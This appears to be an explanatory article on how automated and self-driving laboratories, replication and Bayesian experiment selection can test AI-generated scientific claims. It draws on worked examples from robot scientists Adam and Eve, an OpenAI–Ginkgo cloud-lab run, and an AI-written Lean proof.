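# Automated laboratories and replication as checks on AI scientific claims

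## What a laboratory test can settle about an AI's claim

In an automated laboratory, robots controlled by software carry out experiments. Researchers have begun to connect such laboratories to AI models that propose hypotheses, because the models produce scientific claims far faster than people can test them, and computation alone can check few of those claims. Computation can check claims most fully in mathematics. In November 2026, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claims about cells or materials have no such checker. If a model predicts that a compound kills a bacterium, a person or a machine has to expose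 the bacterium to the compound and measure what happens.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who built the early robot scientists Adam and Eve, distinguishes plain automation from the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results determine the next choice. This repeated cycle of proposing, running and analysing experiments is called the closed loop. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments its users submit remotely, as code or structured instructions. It need not close the loop, since users can choose the experiments themselves.

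How easily people can check a result largely determines how early they can hand the work to an AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), calls this property of a task its verifiability, meaning the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. Formal proofs are highly verifiable, so people can delegate them without trusting the agent, because a proof checker can validate the result. Open-ended research is much less verifiable, so whoever delegates it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. When an outcome is hard to check precisely, the paper advises splitting the task until each piece has a result that someone can check.

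### Verifier's law

A verifier is any procedure that takes a claim and returns a verdict on it, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an experiment. Verifiers matter for training AI as well as for trusting it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Each attempt needs a score, which a good verifier can supply. Wei lists the conditions that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality with little noise, and the scores rank solutions instead of merely passing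 or failing them.

Laboratory tests are reasonably good for ranking, since an instrument returns a number, and robots can run many tests in parallel. But the tests are slow and their results are noisy. Wei's example of a claim that is easy to state but slow to check is that a diet of bison and broccoli benefits the general population, which would take years to establish.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has now solved most of them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without a fast, objective check seldom become popular, so the record includes few tasks that are hard to check. It is good evidence about what AI masters first, but weak evidence about how AI performs on such tasks.

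Biology is largely in the second group. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls designing the best experiment a "hard-hard problem", meaning that it is hard to solve and that a proposed solution is hard to verify. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draw the same contrast with mathematics, where methods can generate and score huge numbers of candidates because each check takes very few resources. A biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Even sciences that run mostly on computers can lack a firm check. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes correctness in physics analyses as probabilistic and often possible to assess only in hindsight.

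### One plate and its vocabulary

Jiao's team avoided part of the difficulty by choosing an experiment with a clear signal. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robot-run laboratories, and set it to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, in a liquid that contains the cell's protein-making machinery. The protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness indicates how much protein it has made. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, one of the model's findings was that spermidine, a natural substance that stabilises nucleic acids, increases the yield.

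Testing that claim is routine laboratory work. A robot fills some wells in a plastic plate with the plain mixture and others with the mixture plus spermidine, waits, and reads the glow. The reading is an assay, a standard procedure that measures one property of a sample. The glow is a proxy, a quantity researchers measure because the one they care about is too slow, costly or hard to measure. Here they measure light to estimate grams of protein. The green protein is also a proxy, for the medicine or enzyme a manufacturer wants. This second substitution is riskier. The Decoder reports that in a test with twelve other proteins, a standard gel method could detect only six.

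The prior is the probability that a claim is true before anyone tests it, such as the probability that spermidine helps before the robot starts the experiment. Researchers can sometimes estimate it from past records. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure that one in ten drugs entering clinical trials is eventually approved, so a drug entering trials has roughly a 10 percent chance of approval if nothing else is known about it.

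Suppose the wells with spermidine glow brighter. The result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again using the same protocol. Repeatability takes work. Early in the OpenAI and Ginkgo project, wells on one plate that should have matched sometimes differed by more than 40 percent, and Ginkgo's staff adjusted reagent concentrations and stock solutions by hand before the median deviation fell to 17 percent. A real gain of 10 percent would be hard to see in two wells that differ by 17 percent by chance. Averaging more wells helps because the random scatter in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of wells, so sixteen wells would bring 17 percent down to about 4 percent.

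Averaging does not reduce systematic error, which recurs each time a laboratory uses the same equipment, materials or method. If the bottle of spermidine is twice as strong as its label states, all sixteen hundred wells will receive twice the intended dose. The remedy is to use a different bottle. Replication means testing the same claim again with newly collected data, ideally in another laboratory, where a second group buys its own spermidine and runs its own plates.

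To reproduce a result, an analyst reruns the original analysis on the original data file, without new laboratory work, and checks whether the reported numbers come out. This catches a spreadsheet error but misses a mislabelled bottle, whose effects are already in the data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of a large 2026 study of social-science papers, treats reproduction as a baseline check on accurate reporting, which leaves open whether the measurement was valid.

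These senses match those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), but many studies use others. In *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, Barba (2018) distinguished authors who use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, authors who call a rerun of the old data reproduction, and authors who call that rerun replication. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). In laboratory work, confusion is most likely to come from metrology, the science of measurement. Its international vocabulary, which Barba quotes, defines reproducibility in terms of different locations, operators and measuring systems. So a chemist who calls an assay reproducible may mean that five laboratories measured the same sample,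 while a statistician may mean that someone reran an analysis on the same data. It is safer to check whether the data, the team or the equipment changed the second time than to rely on the label.

### Four properties of a verifier

Methods of checking a claim differ in how much they cost, how long they take, how often their results are wrong, and how much of the claim they test.

| Verifier | Cost | Delay | Sources of error | What the verdict covers |
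|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Computer time | Minutes, even for a very long proof | Bugs in the checker, which are rare | The whole formal statement, but not its match with the intended claim |
| Software test | Computer time | Usually seconds to minutes | Faults that the tests do not exercise | Behaviour on the tested inputs |
| Plate assay | Reagents and robot time, from tens of dollars a run | Usually hours to days | Scatter between wells; systematic error | One property of particular samples under particular conditions |
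| Clinical trial | By far the highest | Years | Chance differences between patient groups; bias in who enrols or drops out | The chosen outcome in the kind of patient enrolled |

The proof checker comes close to the ideal in every column. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took almost 28 minutes on 80. Checkers can have bugs, though. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in 2026 in Lean's kernel, the small core program that every proof has to pass, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers encouraged more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

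A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement expresses what people meant, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*. For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk of a mismatch was small because experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's main library, and two separate tools confirmed that the new proof established exactly that statement. A new conjecture would not have a formal statement that experts had already vetted.

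The gap between passing a test and being right is wider for software tests. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a paper about a platform for analysing brain scans, gives the example of an automatic check that awards a score of 0.8 because the command ran and the required files and statistics exist. A separate scientific review can still block the same work, for instance because information leaked between data sets that should have been kept apart, or because the write-up claims more than the analysis supports.

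Laboratory and clinical tests involve a trade-off between speed and relevance that is mostly absent from mathematics. A plate assay is quick because it measures a proxy for the outcome people care about, whereas a clinical trial is slow because researchers must wait for that outcome to occur in patients. The trial is also only part of drug development, which takes roughly 10 to 15 years from the discovery of a target to approval in the United States, according to OpenAI figures cited by Axios. An AI that learns from plate assays therefore gets many results on the proxy and very few on the outcome itself.

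People rely on expert opinion for the parts of a claim that no instrument can test. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes life-science tasks with an average of 25 expert-written marking criteria each, because for many of the tasks the final answer alone does not show whether the work was sound. Ding and colleagues rank verifiers in eight levels by how reliably a pass implies truth and how hard the check is to game. Physical experiments rank third, below proofs and software tests, human experts rank sixth, and a model's judgment of its own output ranks last.

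### Ground truth and evidence

Ground truth is the outcome used to score a claim or a judge. An experimental result counts as ground truth in the sense that it does not depend on how confident or fluent the model was. King adds that nature may be noisy but is not trying to deceive anyone, an assumption that cannot safely be made in business or war. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses experiments this way in Bio-Probe, an internal evaluation. The model reads a hypothesis and its experimental context, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The answer key consists of 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

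That key is made of measurements, which can be wrong. If two of the 21 results came from a mislabelled tube, a model that correctly predicted what the cells do would be marked wrong on both. Only a simulation removes this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a benchmark whose data the company generates from a causal structure it wrote, so its staff know the true answer, but the data don't come from a real organism.

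An experiment is also only evidence because it shows less than people tend to read into it. Ding and colleagues observe that an assay shows whether a result occurred, but a model can run a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and then attach an unsupported explanation that nothing in the loop will catch. Brighter wells support the claim that spermidine raised the reading, but showing that it did so by stabilising nucleic acids would take a different experiment, perhaps one that tracks how long the RNA survives with and without spermidine. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project cut the cost of the green protein by 40 percent against the best published figure, but The Decoder notes that the gains are difficult to attribute because the DNA template and the cell extract improved during the same rounds as the recipes.

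Negative results are no easier to interpret. Dim wells may mean that spermidine has no effect or that the robot dispensed nothing, and the plate alone doesn't show which. The National Academies caution that a failed replication need not mean that anyone made a mistake, since it can expose an unknown source of variation, and that finding out which happened takes time and money. Proof checkers have a milder form of this problem. Two older checkers could not process the Riemann proof, but Sutherland was able to identify the single construction they did not support, and a newer version of one of them accepted the proof.

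How much one test can settle depends heavily on the claim's wording. A well-run assay can largely settle whether spermidine at a particular concentration makes a particular mixture a fifth brighter. The broader claim that spermidine improves protein production would need tests with other proteins, in other cell extracts and at other laboratories.

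## Turning a claim into an experiment a machine can run

A laboratory robot can dispense liquids, move plates and read instruments, but researchers or their software must turn a scientific claim into instructions for those tasks before the robot can test it. They first derive a measurable prediction from the claim. They choose controls, comparison samples that show what happens without the supposed cause. They then write a protocol, convert it into commands for particular machines, and fix a decision rule for which results will count for or against the claim. Each step can narrow the claim, so the experiment may test less than it originally asserted.

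### Adam and the missing yeast genes

The steps are easy to follow with the robot scientist Adam, because its builders recorded them in formal logic. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes Adam's semi-automated predecessor, which was meant to work out what yeast genes did by experimenting on strains that each lacked one gene. Biologists already knew the answers, so the team could score it. Its method of choosing experiments cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

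King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, then gave Adam a problem whose answer nobody knew. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and a gene carries the instructions for making it. For some reactions in yeast, biologists believed an enzyme existed but did not know which gene encoded it. They call these orphan enzymes. Adam looked up genes that encode the same type of enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and proposed the closest matches.

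*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a claim in Adam's notation: encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'). This means that the yeast gene YBR166C encodes an enzyme of class 1.1.1.25. Adam's instruments could not observe this relation directly, so the software derived a second statement from it, that a particular nutrient affects the growth of a strain lacking that gene. Such a strain should lack one step in a chain of reactions, so feeding it a compound from near that step should change its growth differently from that of normal yeast. To find suitable compounds, Adam searched a model of yeast metabolism, which had about 1,200 genes and 800 compounds. It looked for compounds within two reactions of the enzyme and used the ones it had in stock.

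The prediction needs controls because a nutrient might help any yeast, and a strain with a missing gene might grow slowly on any food. Adam therefore grew normal yeast and the deletion strain, each with and without the nutrient. What matters is a difference between two differences:

(deletion strain with nutrient − deletion strain without) − (normal yeast with nutrient − normal yeast without)

If the claim is true, this quantity should not be zero. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, each of the four combinations filled 24 wells of a 96-well plate. The software arranged the combinations in Latin squares, which spread them evenly over rows and columns so that a warm edge of the plate would not affect one more than the others.

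Software turned the layout into volumes for the liquid-handling robots. Adam took strains from a freezer, grew them, and moved a set quantity of cells into the test wells. It then measured the cloudiness of each well, a proxy for the number of cells, at least every half hour for up to five days. Two biologists designed the general format of the experiments, including the growth media and conditions, according to the University of Cambridge.

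To decide whether a hypothesis passed, Adam fitted a smooth curve to each well's readings and extracted features such as the growth rate and the delay before growth began. It then used a machine-learning classifier to try to distinguish the deletion strain's response to the nutrient from the normal strain's. The software shuffled the labels on the wells and reran the classifier many times to find out how often chance would do as well. The hypothesis passed if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles matched the accuracy with the real labels.

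Fixing such a rule before the run is important because one hypothesis can have several chances to pass. Adam tested up to 11 nutrients per gene. If a gene had no effect, and passing any one of 11 independent tests were enough, the hypothesis would pass about 43 percent of the time, assuming a 5 percent false-positive rate per test. So the rule has to specify both the threshold and how to combine the results for different nutrients.

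Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and 18 of the hypotheses passed. Five of the 18 already had strong support in the literature that was missing from Adam's database, and one was probably wrong. King, Rowland and colleagues report the other 12 as new findings. Adam also missed one gene that the literature supports, because its growth data fell short of the threshold. The team purified the proteins encoded by three of the 20 genes and confirmed directly that each carried out the predicted reaction. One of those three genes was already in the literature, so direct enzyme tests support only two of the 12 new findings, and the other ten rest mainly on growth curves.

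Adam was probably wrong about a gene called BCY1. It proposed that the gene encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 nutrients affected the strain lacking the gene as predicted, and a result this clear would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. But earlier experiments had shown that BCY1 helps to control a kinase, a protein that regulates other enzymes, and losing that control could disturb growth in the same way. Adam's software could not generate this explanation because its model of metabolism contained reactions but no control mechanisms. Sparkes and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect, but say the gene may do both jobs.

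More wells would not have helped, because both explanations predict the same growth curves. Sverchkov and Craven (2017) state in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* that an experiment is least informative when its outcome is consistent with all the candidate models. To distinguish the two explanations for BCY1, someone would have to test the purified protein for glutaminase activity.

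### Language models and the robot Eve

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since connected language models to Eve, a drug-discovery robot that has also retested claims from cancer papers. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the language models design experiments, but logic and statistics supply most of the hypotheses. A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, such as which deletion strains tolerate lithium poorly. A regression then linked these patterns to amino acid levels inside the strains, producing 1,933 hypotheses of the form "cells with less arginine resist caffeine better".

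The language model, a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote several plans for testing each selected hypothesis, and a second copy chose the best. After a person checked the plan for safety, a third copy rewrote it as a structured file. Software compared the file with the original hypothesis and, if the file failed a check, requested a new one, up to three times. (GPT-5's designs in the Ginkgo run likewise had to fit a fixed schema.) Ordinary programs then laid out the plate and generated the robot commands. People prepared the stock solutions, carried some plates between machines and transferred files to computers not on the network.

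Each experiment combined a stressor, such as caffeine, with doses of an amino acid. The analysis fitted a model that, leaving out the controls, amounts to

log(growth) = a + b·stressor + c·dose + d·(stressor × dose)

The hypothesis is about d, which is positive if the amino acid protects yeast from the stressor and negative if it makes the stressor more harmful. d serves the same purpose as Adam's difference between differences. As a negative control, the system chose another amino acid that its regression had not linked to the pattern.

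Eve ran new experiments for eight hypotheses, and the team checked a ninth against data from an earlier control. For three of the nine, growth changed in the predicted direction and the team judged the effect specific to the chosen compound. Each hypothesis also assumed that the added compound would build up inside the cells, which the team checked with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. Only one of the three, on arginine and caffeine, also passed this check. In the second, glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine but did not accumulate in the cells, so the researchers suspect that some product of glutamate is responsible. The third, a follow-up that the system derived from its own earlier data, correctly predicted that the compound aminoadipate would partly protect yeast from formic acid, but aminoadipate did not accumulate as expected either.

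Even the arginine result depends on how strict the test for the control is. Arginine cut the growth of caffeine-treated yeast by a further 19 percent per millimole per litre, which compounds to about 65 percent at 5 millimoles per litre. Alanine, the control, cut it by 32 percent at that dose. The team counted arginine's effect as specific because alanine's was smaller. But the team's formal definition of a hypothesis includes an optional condition that the control should not produce the predicted outcome at all, which this result would fail. A decision rule fixed in advance would have to specify how much smaller the control's effect must be.

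Some failures were informative. For example, the system predicted that lysine would make yeast less able to withstand very sugary surroundings, but lysine protected it. The team tested less than half a percent of the 1,933 hypotheses, starting with those the regression weighted most heavily, so the results are a poor guide to the rest. The language models also had trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions, sometimes reversing the direction of an effect. In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), King says that people remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

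### What written protocols leave out

Eve could run these plans because engineers had already settled how it grows, samples and measures yeast. A protocol written for people leaves many of these details open. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from equipment manuals. In "Incubate for 24 hours", the 24 hours might start when someone sends the command or when the temperature settles, and one manual recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches its target. "Wash plate" does not specify how close to the bottom of the well the washer draws off liquid, or whether the plate soaks first, and both can change how much liquid is left. Some centrifuges are set by speed in revolutions per minute and others by force, and the same speed produces twice the force in a rotor with twice the radius.

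A robot fills gaps in a written protocol with its default settings, so two laboratories can load the same protocol and run different experiments without either machine reporting an error. An incubator whose calibration has lapsed may also display the right temperature while its chamber is at a different one.

People fill the gaps with tacit knowledge, skill they pick up at the bench and rarely write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice could make up for a lack of it. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, to work either with language models (77) or with the internet alone (76). Participants had eight weeks to complete hands-on laboratory tasks by themselves. The main analysis counted the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as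 not completing the tasks. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

Some people took this as evidence that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, while others thought that the models of mid-2025 were too weak. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found support for the second view (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). They looked at a planning step that required no manual skill, in which participants had to choose materials from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step with AI help as correct because their orders included the right materials, but many had also ordered wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method, which left 29 with a workable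 plan. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 percent of the original 56 but 41 percent of the 29.

So bad planning probably explains some of what had looked like clumsiness at the bench, though it is hard to say how much. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful workers, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench even with a sound plan. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, but a new trial would be needed to show whether better advice raises the success rate. The difference between planning errors and poor bench skills matters for automated laboratories because a robot can replace unskilled hands but will still carry out a wrong plan.

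### Experiments written as code

Yang and colleagues propose to close the gaps in protocols by writing experiments as code. A scientist or an AI model specifies what the experiment should do, such as dispense a given volume from a pump at a given rate. A compiler translates this into commands for the particular pump, adds the steps that have to come first, and rejects settings outside the device's limits. During the run, the software tracks every instrument's state. It allows a request to heat a sample to 80°C only if the heater is free, calibrated and able to reach that temperature safely.

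The team tried this on Clio, an automated battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. Clio's older scripts always measured a liquid's density and viscosity along with its conductivity, even when nobody needed them. The new version measured only the conductivity of lithium sulfate solutions, at six concentrations, and its results agreed with measurements published in 1988. This shows that the software can correctly coordinate a pump, a valve and a measuring instrument in one laboratory. Yang and colleagues also intend the same code to run in laboratories with different equipment, which would be a much stronger test of whether it captures everything a written protocol leaves out.

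### Laboratories that configure themselves

Code of this kind still works only if someone has already connected the instruments and programmed the robots to use them. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do part of that work. Their system starts from a scientific goal, photographs of the room and the devices' existing software controls. It builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, and practises movements there before trying them on real equipment. Once a movement works reliably, the system saves it as an ordinary program that runs without the language model, which was too slow to control every step of a chemical procedure.

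In the main physical test, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. It wrote 236 commands for a pipetting robot, checked them in a simulator and locked the file against changes. A robotic arm then sealed the plate and placed it in a reader, which recorded the glow for eight hours. The plate covered 48 combinations of ingredients and acidity, and the brightest wells were among the most alkaline. In other physical tests, the system loaded a plate into a chemical analyser built for manual use, and designed, printed and installed a missing vial holder. On an existing flow-chemistry platform, it learned to predict when liquid would reach a sensor, to within 1.4 seconds over 12 new trials.

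The more ambitious demonstrations were run only in simulation. They included a workflow linking several robot workstations, a new layout for a sealed glovebox, and a robot that carries samples between floors of a building still under construction. In the physical work, people approved the plans, mixed the stock solutions by hand and helped set a needle's working depth, which the cameras could not determine. Some devices failed without sending an error message, so the system could not detect the failures. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time the approach saves, but they name this as the next step.

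### How much of a claim survives

These tools widen the range of experiments a machine can run, but experiments can test some kinds of claim far more fully than others. They can most fully test a claim like "this recipe yields more", because an instrument can often measure the yield itself or something close to it. Clio tested six concentrations of lithium sulfate, spaced 0.43 moles per kilogram apart, and found the highest conductivity at 2.15. The true peak could lie anywhere between 1.72 and 2.58, and further runs could locate it. Conductivity is only a partial proxy for a good battery liquid, because it doesn't measure whether the voltage stays stable or how quickly the materials degrade.

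To test the claim "this compound was made", a machine has to identify the substance as well as measure how much of it there is. The plate reader in the quantum-dot experiment measured changes in light that were consistent with growing cadmium sulfide crystals. But other substances can glow at similar wavelengths, and brightness is not a measure of the product's structure or purity. X-ray diffraction, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays, would test the claim more directly.

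A claim that a gene causes a particular effect loses more when it is turned into an experiment, because the measurement usually comes several steps after the supposed cause. Adam's growth curves showed that removing BCY1 changed how yeast responded to nutrients, but not which of the gene's possible functions was responsible. The Chalmers team measured one intermediate step, the amount of each compound inside the cells, and in two of its three apparent successes the expected mechanism did not hold up. Without that measurement, all three would have looked like confirmations of the full hypothesis.

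A robot can test very little of the claim "this drug helps patients." It can expose cells to the drug and measure whether they change, but the result doesn't show whether a safe dose reaches the right tissue, what else the drug does to the body, or whether the change in the cells affects the course of the disease. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the developers of Robin, an AI system that proposes drug treatments, describe its outputs as hypotheses that still need the standard preclinical and clinical tests.

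## How a self-driving laboratory chooses and runs experiments

Once researchers have turned a claim into a test a robot can run, they usually face far more possible experiments than any laboratory can carry out. A mixture with ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, has almost ten million versions. In *Toward Self-Driving Laboratory 2.0 for Chemistry and Materials Discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) argue that a self-driving laboratory advances by running more experiments per hour, getting more information from each one, and turning data into knowledge more efficiently. Faster robots mainly increase the number of experiments, but how much information each one provides depends largely on how the laboratory chooses it.

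### Predicting recipes nobody has tried

*La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian optimisation as the method of choice for many of these searches in chemistry. It combines a statistical model of the results so far with a rule for picking the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) sets out the usual loop. The laboratory runs a few starting experiments, software fits the model to the results, and the rule scores every candidate experiment. The robot runs the candidate with the highest score, the software adds the result to the data, and the cycle repeats until the results reach a target or stop improving.

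The model is usually a Gaussian process. For any untested recipe x, it gives a predicted result μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar recipes give similar results. A common formula for how closely the results at two settings, x and x′, should vary together is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The constant s sets how much results vary overall. The length scale ℓ sets how far a setting has to move before the result is likely to change much. If ℓ is 5°C, results at temperatures 5°C apart have a correlation of 0.61, and results 15°C apart have a correlation of 0.01. A measurement at 30°C is therefore a fairly good guide to the result at 35°C and almost useless for predicting the result at 45°C.

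Far from any tested recipe, the prediction returns to a default value. A high default makes unexplored regions look promising, while a low one keeps the search close to what has already worked. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a project on strontium titanate thin films in which the software picked a new default at random before each run, from within the range of results so far, to keep the search from getting stuck near an early success. The project obtained high-quality films after 44 runs.

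The model also needs an estimate of the measurement noise. If the estimate is zero, the fitted curve passes through every reading, and chance differences between matching wells look like real effects. If it is too high, the curve smooths over real peaks. Repeat measurements are the most direct way to estimate the noise. They matter even more when the noise changes with the conditions, for instance when a furnace holds its temperature less steadily at very high heat. Without repeats, the software can't easily distinguish a change in the material from a change in the noise.

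### Improvement or information

A widely used rule for picking the next experiment is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero:

EI(x) = average of max(0, f(x) − best)

Here f(x) is the true result for recipe x, which the model knows only as a bell-shaped range of possibilities. For such a range the average works out as

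EI(x) = (μ − best) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal bell curve at z. A candidate can score well because its predicted result is high or because the prediction is very uncertain, so the rule balances refining good recipes against exploring new ones.

Someone who is testing a claim needs a different rule, because the most useful experiment may be one that produces very little protein. The natural choice is the experiment that should reduce uncertainty about the claim most for its cost. If the claim has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

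H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and 0 when the answer is certain. The score is then

information per dollar = (H now − average H after the result) / cost

Suppose the best mixture so far makes 1.00 gram of protein per litre, and the laboratory also wants to know whether spermidine raises the yield of a plain mixture. The prior for that claim is 50 percent. The laboratory has three candidate experiments, with invented numbers:

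| Experiment | Cost | Predicted yield (g/L) | Expected improvement (g/L) | Chance of a correct verdict on spermidine | Expected information (bits) | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixture with more buffer | $10 | 1.05 ± 0.10 | 0.070 | No better than a guess | 0 | 0 |
| Plain mixture with and without spermidine, few wells | $20 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | Almost 0 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.027 |
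| The same comparison, many wells | $100 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | Almost 0 | 99% | 0.92 | 0.009 |

The extra buffer experiment has the highest expected improvement. Its z is 0.5, so its score is 0.05 × 0.69 + 0.10 × 0.35, or about 0.070. The run could produce a better recipe, but it has no wells without spermidine for comparison, so it cannot test the claim. The small comparison gives the most information per dollar, and would move the probability of the claim from 50 percent to either 90 or 10 percent. The large comparison would give more information in total, but costs five times as much.

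Repeating the small comparison would add only about 0.21 bits, because the first run has already removed much of the uncertainty. It would still be better value than the large comparison, provided the two runs do not share a systematic error, such as a mislabelled bottle of spermidine.

Laboratories often want both a good recipe and an explanation, so *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a score that adds the expected usefulness of the result to the expected information and subtracts penalties for cost and risk. People still have to decide how much weight each part gets. Adam's predecessor mainly tested claims, looking for the cheapest way to identify what yeast genes do. Most of the systems below look for good recipes.

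Expected improvement also has a problem with noisy assays. The "best result so far" is the highest of many readings, so it is more likely than most to have been raised by chance. After thousands of wells, the recipe that looks best will usually do worse on a retest. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that the software may propose repeating a recipe, which can confirm an apparent optimum.

### Cheap measurements in place of costly ones

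A laboratory can also save money by choosing how to measure each sample. If it has measured some samples both cheaply and expensively, it can fit a model such as

costly result = ρ · cheap result + δ(x)

where ρ is a scaling factor and δ(x) is a correction that depends on the recipe. The model then predicts the costly result for samples that have had only the cheap test.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes letting an AI agent make this choice in a laboratory that 3D-prints metal. A quick hardness test would stand in for a tensile test, in which a machine pulls a sample until it breaks. The agent would order the tensile test only when the predicted strength was too uncertain. For example, if a part must withstand 500 megapascals, a prediction of 600 ± 20 is probably enough to accept the part, while 510 ± 20 is not. Both predictions are equally uncertain, so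 a good rule also has to consider how close the prediction is to the required value.

Hardness is a reasonable proxy for strength within one family of alloys, where the two rise together. Hur and Lee warn against relying on it when hidden pores cause the metal to break, because a hardness test cannot detect them. The reading would look normal, so the model could make a wrong prediction with high confidence. One safeguard would be to pull apart a few samples chosen at random from those with high-confidence predictions. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory and have not yet measured the savings.

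Whether a cheap test is worth running depends on its cost and on how often it settles the question. In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) varied both the cost ratio and the informativeness of the cheap source to find out when the approach is worth using. For example, a laboratory might run the cheap test on every sample and the full measurement only on those the test doesn't settle. If the test costs a tenth as much as the full measurement and settles 70 percent of cases, the average cost per sample falls to 40 percent of the cost of a full measurement. If it costs half as much and settles 40 percent of cases, the average rises to 110 percent, so the laboratory would do better without it.

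### How much faster than chance or people

To measure how much an optimiser helps, researchers compare it with a reference method on the same problem. The acceleration factor is

AF = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the optimiser needs

to reach the same result. The enhancement factor instead compares the best results after the same number of experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected published acceleration factors and found values from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Random choice was the most common reference. Someone choosing recipes at random needs 69 tries for an even chance of hitting one in the top 1 percent, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is one half. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12.

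The acceleration factor depends heavily on which result is chosen as the target. Gongora and colleagues compared their system, which searched for tough 3D-printed structures, with a grid of 600 designs. The factor was 18 when the target was the best structure in the grid, but 56 when it was the best one the optimiser found within a time limit.

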